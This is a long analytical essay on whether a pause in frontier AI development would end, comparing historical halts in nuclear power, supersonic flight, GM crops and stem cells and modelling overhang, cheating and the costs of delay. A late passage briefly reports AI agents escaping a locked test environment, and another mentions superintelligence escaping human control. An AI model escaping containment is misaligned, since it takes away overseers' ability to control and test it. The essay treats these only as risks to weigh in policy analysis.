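Barnett's main example of a temporary halt that became permanent is Germany's shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government closed them for three months and ordered a safety review of all seventeen German reactors. The reviewers found the plants fairly robust against floods and power failures, but less so against aircraft crashes. Parliament still voted that summer to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government had never promised that plants could reopen if they passed the review.

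Still, Germany is a weaker example of a temporary halt becoming permanent than it looks, because it had already planned to give up nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002, and the 2010 decision to run the reactors longer only postponed the closures. In 2011 Germany returned to roughly its earlier timetable, and the three-month halt made that reversal easier.

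Germany hasn't reversed its phase-out. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but his coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contained no plan to undo it. The utilities accepted €2.4 billion in compensation and have shown no interest in restarting their plants. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria, once one of the country's largest nuclear plants. Neighbouring Belgium, by contrast, repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the Swiss government proposed that year to lift its ban on new reactors.

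### Supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the US government produced 1,253 of these booms over Oklahoma City to see how people would react, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with them. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited surveys like this one when it banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973.

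According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA acknowledged at the time that the rule could change. But the rule limited speed rather than noise, so a quiet supersonic airliner would have been just as illegal as a loud one. That gave manufacturers little reason to spend money on quieter designs.

The ban was still in force in late August 2026, after 53 years, but it may end soon. In 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, and DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) describes the agency's proposal to replace it with a noise standard. The order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. Environmental groups and noise campaigners are preparing to object.

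Better technology helped bring this about. The shape of NASA's experimental X-59, shown on a test flight in AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026), softens the boom to a "thump". An American company, Boom Supersonic, also now stands to gain. It broke the sound barrier with a small demonstrator in January 2025 and hopes to have an airliner operating by the end of the decade, according to Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight*. In 1973 hardly anyone had such plans. Congress had stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner two years earlier, and most airlines had dropped their options to buy Concorde, which burned a lot of fuel. The ban probably explains only part of the long gap.

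### Why some halts ended

| Halt | Who controlled it | Stated end | Who wanted a restart | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The researchers | A conference and containment rules | Most of the field | Ended in 1975 |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government | A new research policy | A few dozen laboratories | Ended in 2017, new halt in 2025 |
| European crop approvals, 1998 | A group of governments | Labelling and tracing rules | Seed companies and exporting countries | Imports resumed in 2004, almost nothing new to grow |
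| Italian reactors, 1987 | Voters and parliament | Five years | Few people after the plants closed | Return approved, no reactor authorised |
| German reactors, 2011 | Government and parliament | Three months | Utilities at first | Phase-out complete |
| Supersonic flight, 1973 | FAA | None | Few people until recently | In force, repeal proposed |

Setting an end date did little to end the halts in Italy or Germany, because politicians had to decide again when the date arrived and voters were still afraid. Conditions worked better when they assigned someone a specific task, such as writing containment rules or a review policy, and made clear that work could resume once the task was done. Europe's labelling rules also ended the formal halt there, though little changed on farms.

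A halt also seems more likely to end if many people would profit from a restart, or if the people who want a restart control the halt. Berg and his colleagues were pausing their own field, and some of them expected the field to be valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. But a restart doesn't need a large industry behind it, since the gain-of-function pause ended even though only a few laboratories stood to benefit.

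Losing skilled people can also make a halt harder to end, though it's hard to tell cause from effect. Researchers who stop for three years can usually pick up where they left off. Italian engineers retired or moved to other work, which made Italy's return harder, but Italy lost their skills because the halt had already lasted so long.

Public attention may also explain the whole pattern. The halts that fully ended concerned laboratory research that most voters never noticed, while the more lasting ones concerned food, accidents and noise. With six cases and at least five differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

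We can't infer from these cases how often temporary halts become permanent, either. Three of the six halts formally ended. Even if the six were a random sample, that would be consistent with anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent of all such halts ending. They aren't a random sample, because people remember Asilomar as a success and Germany as a warning, while a halt that ended quietly after six months would probably be missing from any list of cases.

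### Would an AI pause end?

Barnett also worries about rules so strict that they amount to a ban, and gives the example of American nuclear power, which has barely grown since 1990. Slower growth in demand for electricity may partly explain that, so Europe's treatment of genetically engineered crops is a better example. Bans on human cloning show that an explicit law can last, but few people stood to make money from human cloning.

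AI companies would have far more to gain from a restart than anyone in these cases, and they would have the money to lobby for it. That makes an indefinite pause less likely than the history of reactors suggests. But much would depend on how the pause began. If companies and researchers agreed on it before any disaster, with a list of precautions to work out, it would resemble the moratorium of 1974. If governments imposed it after AI had killed many people, it would look more like Italy in 1987, and a written end date might do little to end it.

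The warning from wolajacy that a pause would cause an AI winter depends on investors leaving and not coming back. Investors had recently shown how nervous they were. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 46 percent of its market value in seven weeks, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis of 914 AI companies on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

But that analysis is mostly evidence against a long AI winter. Investment in particular kinds of AI has often collapsed, for example by 67 percent in computer vision, but total private investment in AI never stayed at half its former level for long, because investors moved their money to other kinds of AI. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, despite warnings of a bubble.

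A pause could still do more damage than those collapses. It would restrict the most promising kind of AI everywhere at once, so investors would have fewer places in the field to put their money. Huxiu also notes that funding now comes largely from big technology companies and from debt, with AI-related bond issues estimated at more than $680 billion. Borrowers would still have to make their payments during a pause.

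The number of investors who left would depend on when they expected the pause to end. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) considers a two-year international halt beginning in 2028, and assumes investors would expect some progress to resume in 2030, but not necessarily at full speed. For an investor who wants a return of 15 percent a year, a two-year delay would reduce the present value of a future profit by 24 percent, which is painful but may well be bearable. A twenty-year delay would reduce it by 94 percent. An AI winter is therefore a serious risk if a halt lasts decades, or if investors expect it to, but much less of a risk if the pause is short and has a believable end.

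Katja Grace has argued that a pause in AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. Grace also thinks that people who worry about this assume today's society is much better able to act than future societies will be. Nuclear power in Italy and supersonic flight support Grace's view to some extent. Voters and officials rejected both technologies, and governments came back to them decades later without anyone having to rediscover how they worked.

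But those returns took 39 and 53 years, and neither has yet produced a reactor or an airline service. Someone thinking about the next thousand years could reasonably call that a brief interruption, but for a patient waiting for a cure that AI might have found, a 39-year delay is little different from a permanent ban.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

Other critics worry that a pause would end with a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. If a pause stopped large training runs but not chip production, developers could use all the new chips at once when the pause ended. People call this stockpile a compute overhang. Better algorithms would add to the overhang by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

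Barnett's halving time for the price of computing allows a rough estimate when combined with one for algorithms. Barnett cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. If $h$ is the halving time for hardware and $a$ the one for algorithms, then after a pause of length $T$ the same budget goes further by a factor of

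$$2^{T/h + T/a}$$

| Length of pause | Cheaper hardware only | Cheaper hardware and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 11 |
| 5 years | 4 | 400 |

The table uses a halving time of two and a half years for hardware. The last column is probably too high for a real pause, because researchers develop many algorithms by testing them in large training runs, which the pause would stop. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training.

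Much of this progress would have happened without the pause, so a jump would bring AI back towards the level it would have reached anyway, not beyond it. The danger is that developers would skip the models in between, from which they might have learned what goes wrong. Officials could avoid this by raising the limits gradually, but Barnett warns that a very slow restart could have much the same effect as an indefinite ban.

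Nuclear testing is the clearest historical example of a jump after a halt. The Soviet Union carried out 34 tests in 1958, none in the next two years, and then 59 in the last four months of 1961. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, more than in any earlier year. Scientists in both countries had kept designing weapons during the moratorium, so they had many designs to test when it ended.

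Even so, the United States didn't make up all the lost tests. At its 1957 rate of 32 a year, it would have carried out 128 tests from 1959 to 1962, but it carried out 106. It had also rushed to test before the halt, carrying out 77 tests in 1958. AI companies that saw a pause coming might similarly hurry to train their largest models first.

None of the other halts clearly led to a sudden advance. Genetic engineering advanced quickly after 1975, but most of the field had never stopped, and the new guidelines held back the riskiest work. Gain-of-function researchers resumed their experiments under a slower system of review. European regulators approved genetically modified crops gradually after 2004, and Italy has no nuclear plants to restart. Fifty years of improvements in materials and computers have helped engineers design a quieter supersonic aircraft, but Boom's planned airliner would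 be slower than Concorde.

A short AI pause would resemble the nuclear moratorium more than these cases, because companies would keep their staff and chips and could go on preparing. If a very long pause drove money and talent out of AI, a sudden jump in capabilities afterward would be less likely, because there would be fewer new chips and algorithms to exploit. If chips and algorithms kept improving quickly during the pause, somebody must still be paying for them, and a restart should be easy. Opponents sometimes warn that a pause would cause both an AI winter and a sudden jump, but the deeper the winter, the smaller the jump should be.

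## Does a slowdown in one place stop the technology elsewhere?

A pause can also fail while it is still in force if developers in other countries continue the work. This is called displacement, where a restricted activity moves to places or groups the restriction doesn't cover. The country that restricts the technology gives up its benefits, and gains little safety if the danger crosses borders. The world as a whole loses less, because people elsewhere still benefit and the restricting country can often buy the product from them.

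Suppose a country does 40 percent of the world's work on some dangerous technology and bans it, and three-quarters of that work moves abroad. The world's total falls by only 10 percent. If the work becomes twice as dangerous where it lands, the total danger rises by 20 percent. The ban makes the world safer only if

$$dk < 1$$

where $d$ is the share of the banned work that moves and $k$ is how many times more dangerous it becomes.

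### Crops in the Americas and Africa

Engineered crops covered 1.7 million hectares in 1996, according to Seed World's *Biotech Crops are the Fastest Adopted Crop Technology* (2019). Europe stopped approving new ones in 1998, which may have slowed their spread but didn't stop it. AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) puts the 2024 area at 209.8 million hectares. The European Union had about 70,000 of them, or one in 3,000, nearly all in Spain, according to the French food safety agency ANSES. Four countries in the Americas (Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada) had 85 percent of the total, according to Inf'OGM, a French website critical of the crops.

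European livestock still eat genetically engineered crops that European farmers aren't allowed to plant. In 2025 the EU bought 11.7 million tonnes of Brazilian soybean meal, half of Brazil's soybean meal exports (S&P Global, 2026), and nearly all Brazilian soybeans are engineered. These imports reduce what Europe loses by its caution, but they also mean the restriction did little for anyone who objected to the crops themselves.

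Europe's caution spread to Africa. In 2002, during a food shortage that threatened nearly three million Zambians, Zambia's government refused American maize because some of it was genetically engineered. The government cited health fears and worried that farmers would plant the grain and lose export sales to Europe. In 2012 Kenya banned imports of engineered food after a French study reported tumours in rats fed engineered maize. The journal retracted the study the next year, but the ban lasted until 2022.

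The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in a 2008 book that European aid, trade and campaign groups had led African governments to regulate engineered crops as Europe did. Those governments also had their own reasons, such as having few trained regulators and not wanting to depend on foreign seed companies, so it is hard to say how much of the delay Europe caused. Europe's influence seems to be fading. In 2024 Ghana joined the countries growing engineered crops, bringing the total to a record 31, according to ISAAA figures quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*. Nigeria introduced drought-tolerant maize the same year (ISAAA, 2026).

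Other countries can copy a slowdown as well as undercut it. African countries' restrictions on engineered crops, copied from Europe, probably did more harm than Europe's own, because African farmers had more to gain from higher yields and African families had less food to spare.

### Reactors in Asia

China had three power reactors in 2000 and 57 by the end of 2024. Utilities worldwide started up 104 reactors and closed 101 between 2005 and 2024. China started 51 of them and closed none, so the number of reactors in the rest of the world fell by 48. South Korea, India and Pakistan also kept building. The AP1000, an American design, first produced power at Sanmen in China in 2018, about five years before the first one in the US state of Georgia.

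Nuclear power grew in Asia mostly for reasons other than the American slowdown. China needed so much electricity that it would presumably have built its reactors whatever Americans did. A reactor in Guangdong can't supply Ohio, so China's reactors did nothing for people living downwind of American coal plants. Experience in building reactors did move to Asia, however. South Korean companies went on to build four in the United Arab Emirates, while American and European builders had to relearn the work, which is one reason their recent plants have cost so much.

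Electricity can cross a land border, though. Italy has no working reactors, but it imports around 15 percent of its electricity, much of it from France and Switzerland, which do. So Italians kept some of the benefit of nuclear power and avoided most of the local risk.

### Stem cells in the United States

American limits on stem cell research give a better measure of displacement, because researchers can compare the field with a similar one that the limits didn't cover. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for work on human embryonic stem cells only if it used existing cell lines. Making new lines meant destroying embryos. Private donors and state governments could still fund work on new lines.

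Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited 16 of the field's early papers, separately for American and foreign authors. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998. If American work lagged further behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference, they attributed the difference to the policy and the uncertainty that preceded it.

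American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The gap was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 but 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 there was no clear gap. The recovery began before much of the money promised by state governments had arrived. Furman and colleagues found that the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they could attract private money. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American institutions recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

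The gap between American and foreign output overstates what science lost. If Americans and foreigners would each have written 100 papers, and 20 of the American ones move abroad, the Americans write 80 and the foreigners 120. American output is then a third below foreign output, but the Americans have lost only a fifth of their papers and the world has lost none. Furman and colleagues found no clear change in worldwide stem cell output compared with RNA interference. We'd expect this if much of the work moved, though with only 16 core papers they could have missed a moderate loss.

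Other researchers doubt that even the United States lost much. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that Americans had a 34 percent share, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that the American share of stem cell papers rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–08. But the field published only 42 papers in its first five years, so the starting share is a weak baseline. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that the policy set American researchers back for a few years before they caught up.

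The policy also changed where the research was done. California, helped by state money, produced 30 percent of American papers in the field, and some scientists in China, India and Brazil saw America's hesitation as their chance to get ahead. Vakili and colleagues found that countries with stricter rules, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, together produced 25 percent of papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible rules produced 37 percent of the RNA interference papers and 54 percent of the stem cell papers.

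A strict national law can therefore slow domestic research, while a limit on public money mostly leads researchers to seek other funding. Frontier AI developers hardly depend on government grants, so a pause would require either a law or the companies' agreement.

### Dangers that cross borders

A restriction that pushes a technology abroad can still protect people at home if the harm stays near where the technology is used. A country that doesn't grow or eat engineered maize can be fairly safe from the allergies and crossbreeding with local plants that some people fear, even if farmers in Iowa grow it. The case of reactors is less clear, because most of the harm from an accident falls near the plant but some can cross borders, as when Chernobyl's fallout reached farms in Britain. Austrians voted in 1978 not to start their only reactor, but the Czechs later built two at Temelín, about 60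 kilometres from the Austrian border.

The harms that supporters of a frontier AI pause fear most, such as a superintelligence escaping human control or a pandemic designed with AI's help, would threaten people even in countries that had never trained a model. A country that paused alone would give up the benefits and remain exposed to the danger. Crops and reactors, the two cases that dominate the debate, are therefore poor guides to what one country could achieve by pausing.

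The ozone agreement is a better guide, since CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them. To keep CFC production from moving to other countries, governments restricted trade in CFCs with those outside the agreement, gave poorer countries more time, and set up a fund to help them switch. Air monitoring also exposed violations, which it couldn't do for a secret AI project. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell.

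### Who could carry on with AI

The few companies that train frontier models all depend on the same chip suppliers. Carlsmith names ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the best chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Inspectors would therefore have a much easier job than if anyone could train a frontier model at home.

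An American pause wouldn't stop developers in other countries. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only months behind the best American models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Algorithms are the bigger problem for a long pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that they halve the computing a developer needs about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If a leader paused and this continued elsewhere, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would draw level in

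$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, though AI that does research could make it faster.

One government can probably enforce a ban on algorithm research within its own borders, but it would struggle to confirm that a rival was doing the same. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that every country was complying would be frightening in itself. Carlsmith also thinks limits on chips might still work for a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable ones for safety research.

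Restarting together would also be difficult. A national regulator can read a company's secrets to judge whether its next model is safe, and keep them from competitors. An international body doing the same job would need inspectors from rival countries, and each government would expect the others' inspectors to pass its secrets home. Such leaks might speed up any hidden projects, and the leading country would have the most to lose from them.

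### When neither side wants to rush

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that the race between the United States and China may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Suppose you think the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If humanity survives a race, the winner shapes the world order. If neither side rushes, each gets an outcome between winning and losing.

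Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but doing so shows how the example works. Say that a world led by your country is worth 1, a world led by your rival 0.5, a mixture 0.75, and extinction nothing. Assume too that if both rush, you get there first. Your expected values are then:

| | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You wait | 0.20 | 0.675 |

A government is better off rushing if its rival rushes and waiting if its rival waits. If the rival sees things the same way, mutual restraint is stable, because neither side gains by breaking it first. Mutual rushing is also stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each government expects the other to do. A government that assumes its rival will cheat has good reason to cheat too.

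Waiting can be better even if you strongly dislike your rival. If the mixture is worth the average of the two outcomes, waiting is better as long as a world led by your rival is worth at least 11 percent as much as a world led by you. But Carlsmith takes the danger of permanent authoritarian rule seriously, and a government that considered such rule nearly as bad as extinction would rush even if its rival waited.

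Beliefs about the risk matter more. If waiting always cuts the risk by four-fifths, as in the example, and the values in the table stay the same, waiting is better only if you put the extinction risk from rushing above about 29 percent. Many people who worry about AI would give a lower figure, and a government that dismissed the risk altogether would rush whatever anyone else did. Restraint would then need inspections and penalties.

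### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds the problem of secret cheating. In this November 2026 model, a follower is six months behind a leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying. (The model implies that share. Nobody has measured it.) If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the simplest version, the time is

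$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gap in capability, $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research.

In one model of two countries racing to build AI, the leader has some room to pause alone. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and works on safety, the chance is 29 percent, slightly higher than the 27 percent when both pause for that long. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches AI that beats human scientists in every field. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower reaches that level too, pausing alone only reduces the chance from 99 to 94 percent.

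Some national rules backfire in the model. Capping the leader's monthly risk raises the world's chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the cap slows the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. All these figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a leader developing AI at full speed, which is far higher than most estimates.

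If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to discover cheating and respond. Under the model's assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two.

The model gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If its rival catches it in time, they go back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance $p$ of being caught in time is high enough that

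$$3.2(1-p) + 1.0p \le 2.5$$

which means a chance of at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep up that chance, and they cost more. Neither government will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, which is what it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The cost reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. In the main example, a planned 36-month pause, this happens in month 18.9.

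| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Can't hold from the start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Can't hold from the start |
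| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so on these figures it would need much cheaper inspections or other safeguards. But the dates aren't forecasts, because the payoffs are invented and the model counts being overtaken as a defeat, even though the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. Even with the inspections, a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three, because it would have only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time.

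The growth in computing power is partly a policy choice. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would put nearly all AI chips in monitored sites, where a secret project would have trouble using them. If an agreement also stopped the follower's computing power from growing, the catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months, and the agreement would not get harder to enforce as the pause went on.

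## What would delaying frontier AI cost, and what must it buy?

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, with roughly 40 years left on average, so together they can expect about 330 billion more years of life, all of which would be lost if humans went extinct. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save people alive today about 330 million life years in expectation. That is close to the largest estimate of the loss from slowing nuclear power, the 318 million life years that Makarin and colleagues attribute to reactors not being built after Chernobyl.

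| Estimated loss | Life years | Equivalent rise in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice in India (Wesseler and Zilberman) | 1.4 million | 0.0004 |
| Golden Rice in eleven countries (Olvera) | 7–12 million | 0.002–0.004 |
| 389 missing reactors, at 21–29 deaths per TWh | 25–35 million | 0.01 |
| Nuclear construction that kept accelerating (Lang) | 238 million | 0.07 |
| Reactors not built after Chernobyl (Makarin and colleagues) | 318 million | 0.1 |

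The third and fourth rows assume that each death from air pollution costs 25 years of life.

These losses don't show whether we should pause AI. For someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent, a pause would have to remove only a hundredth of that risk to match the largest figure in the table. But this comparison leaves out the losses from getting better AI later, which could also be far larger than the losses from delaying crops and reactors. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could have given each of them ten more years, every year of delay would lose 620 million life years, almost twice the largest nuclear estimate.

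### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He prefers this to the Russian roulette comparison that people who fear superintelligence often make, in which the safe choice is not to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today.

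The first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If it succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If the launch has a chance $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

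$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent infectious diseases and accidents. But the estimate is conservative only to someone who already expects superintelligence to end ageing, which no medicine has yet come close to doing.

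Bostrom adds in a footnote that $x$ can also stand for the expected share of people killed. One reader pointed out that the same calculation would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so adding up life years can't be the whole of ethics, even for people who care only about the living.

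The calculation is also a poor test of a pause because it leaves out the option of launching later, and even the Berkeley treaty isn't meant to be permanent.

### How much safety a wait must buy

A simpler test compares launching now with launching a year from now. Suppose success would give everyone alive at the time a life so long that one more ordinary year hardly matters. Let $p$ be the risk of a launch now, $q$ the risk a year later, and $m$ the share of people who die during the year.

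If the launch happens now, each person has a chance of $1-p$ of reaching the long life. If it happens in a year, they first have to survive the year and then the launch, so their chance is $(1-m)(1-q)$. Waiting is better if

$$(1-m)(1-q) > 1-p$$

which rearranges to

$$p - q > m(1-q)$$

With 62 million deaths among 8.3 billion people, $m$ is 0.75 percent. If the risk after waiting is 20 percent, the right side is 0.0075 × 0.8, or 0.006. The break-even risk reduction, meaning the fall in the chance of catastrophe needed to justify the delay, is therefore 0.6 percentage points. A year's wait is justified if the risk of launching now is more than 20.6 percent.

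Amodei recommends a wait of up to 90 days, which would have to reduce risk by much less. About 15 million people die worldwide in 90 days, or 0.18 percent of the population, so the wait breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.15 percentage points.

The same formula shows what share of the original risk a wait has to remove.

| Risk of launching now | 90-day wait | One-year wait | 20-year wait |
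|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 75% | Can't break even |
| 5% | 3.5% | 14% | Can't break even |
| 20% | 0.7% | 3% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 16% |

The last column assumes today's death rate throughout, so it is too low, because today's population would age.

If the risk is 20 percent, a year of safety work has to remove only one part in 33 of it to justify a one-year pause, which seems modest. If the risk is below 1 percent, as Hanson believes, the work would have to remove at least three-quarters of it. So two people who agree on the value of life and the pace of safety research can still disagree about a one-year pause because they estimate the risk differently. The table also shows that a halt of several decades is much harder to justify. A one-year pause that stretched to twenty years would have to meet the standard in the last column.

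The cut in risk needed to justify waiting also varies with age. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year should want a cut of 4 percentage points before agreeing to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old should need only 0.06. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a government giving extra weight to the worst off should move faster. In his view, concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a longer delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want a shorter one for their grandparents'.

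### How long to wait

The test can be repeated each year until waiting no longer pays. Bostrom does this with a model in which the risk starts at $p_0$ and safety research lowers it at a steady rate $r$. The death rate is $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after a successful one. The best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. At that moment, a little more safety research saves exactly as many expected life years as a little more waiting loses.

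In Bostrom's model, if the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, or 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. The best wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch at once.

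These results depend heavily on the death rate, $m_0$. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 percent a year because someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 40 years on average. But actual risk changes with age, and most people are far from old age. Only 0.75 percent of people die in a given year, so the model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it is. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the first example rises from 8 months to 11 years, or perhaps 10 if we account for the population aging.

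Bostrom's other versions change the answer in both directions. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait is zero again. (In this version, the actual death rate would make it about two and a half years.)

Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When Bostrom adds a typical degree of this reluctance to his model, based on studies by health economists, the best delay rises from zero to 1.1 years. Because reasonable changes to the model can move the best delay between zero and eleven years, it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a date.

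### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research when superintelligence first becomes possible, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it and use it to speed up their own work.

In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after a system is ready, then 25 percent a year for a year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the risk is about 10 percent. For a starting risk of 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and for 80 percent or more, it is 6.3 years.

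The recommended pauses tend to end exactly when one of the three assumed stages of research ends, which happens after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Bostrom invented the stage lengths for illustration, so the results mainly show that ending a pause makes sense when progress slows sharply.

If developers could also choose how quickly to reach superintelligence, Bostrom's model often favours reaching it quickly and pausing afterwards. In one scenario where superintelligence is five years away and has a 20 percent risk, the best plan is to build it at once, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years. This is an argument against pausing today, even for someone who accepts that the danger is great.

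The advice depends on researchers being able to study a finished superintelligence without releasing it. OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment, and a much more capable system would presumably be harder to contain. If building a superintelligence is itself dangerous, the best time to pause is before anyone has built one. An early pause also makes more sense if, as Amodei argues, today's models are already worth studying.

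Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests. A system with a 20 percent risk fails each test 20 percent of the time, so a few tests can identify a very risky system but can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. In one scenario, testing raises the average optimal wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers don't keep delaying systems that pass. As in the real option model of Golden Rice, waiting is worth more if someone is likely to learn something and act on it. A pause that ended on a fixed date regardless of test results would lose some of this value.

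Bostrom warns that a badly planned pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might be less willing to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development from companies to armies, which might be more interested in weapons and less open to outside scrutiny. He thinks a safer kind of pause is for the leading company to use its lead to take precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

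### Nobody has measured the rate

Every calculation so far needs a figure for how fast delay lowers the risk, and nobody has one. Anthropic says it fixed security problems during its six-week delay, but we can't calculate how much those fixes lowered the chance of extinction, because some of the problems may have been trivial and one may have mattered more than all the others together.

We can't get this figure from forecasts either. Thoughtful people put the total risk anywhere from under 1 percent to near certainty, so nobody could detect a fall from 20.6 to 20 percent. Supporters of a pause can reasonably say that a year of work by many good researchers should remove a thirty-third of almost any technical risk. Opponents can answer that safety research might achieve little without more capable models to study, or that competitors who ignored the pause would make the best use of the extra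 time. Past slowdowns give us some evidence of what we lose by delaying a technology, but we can infer very little about how much safer a pause would make AI from how much safer delays made nuclear reactors.

### What a pause would postpone

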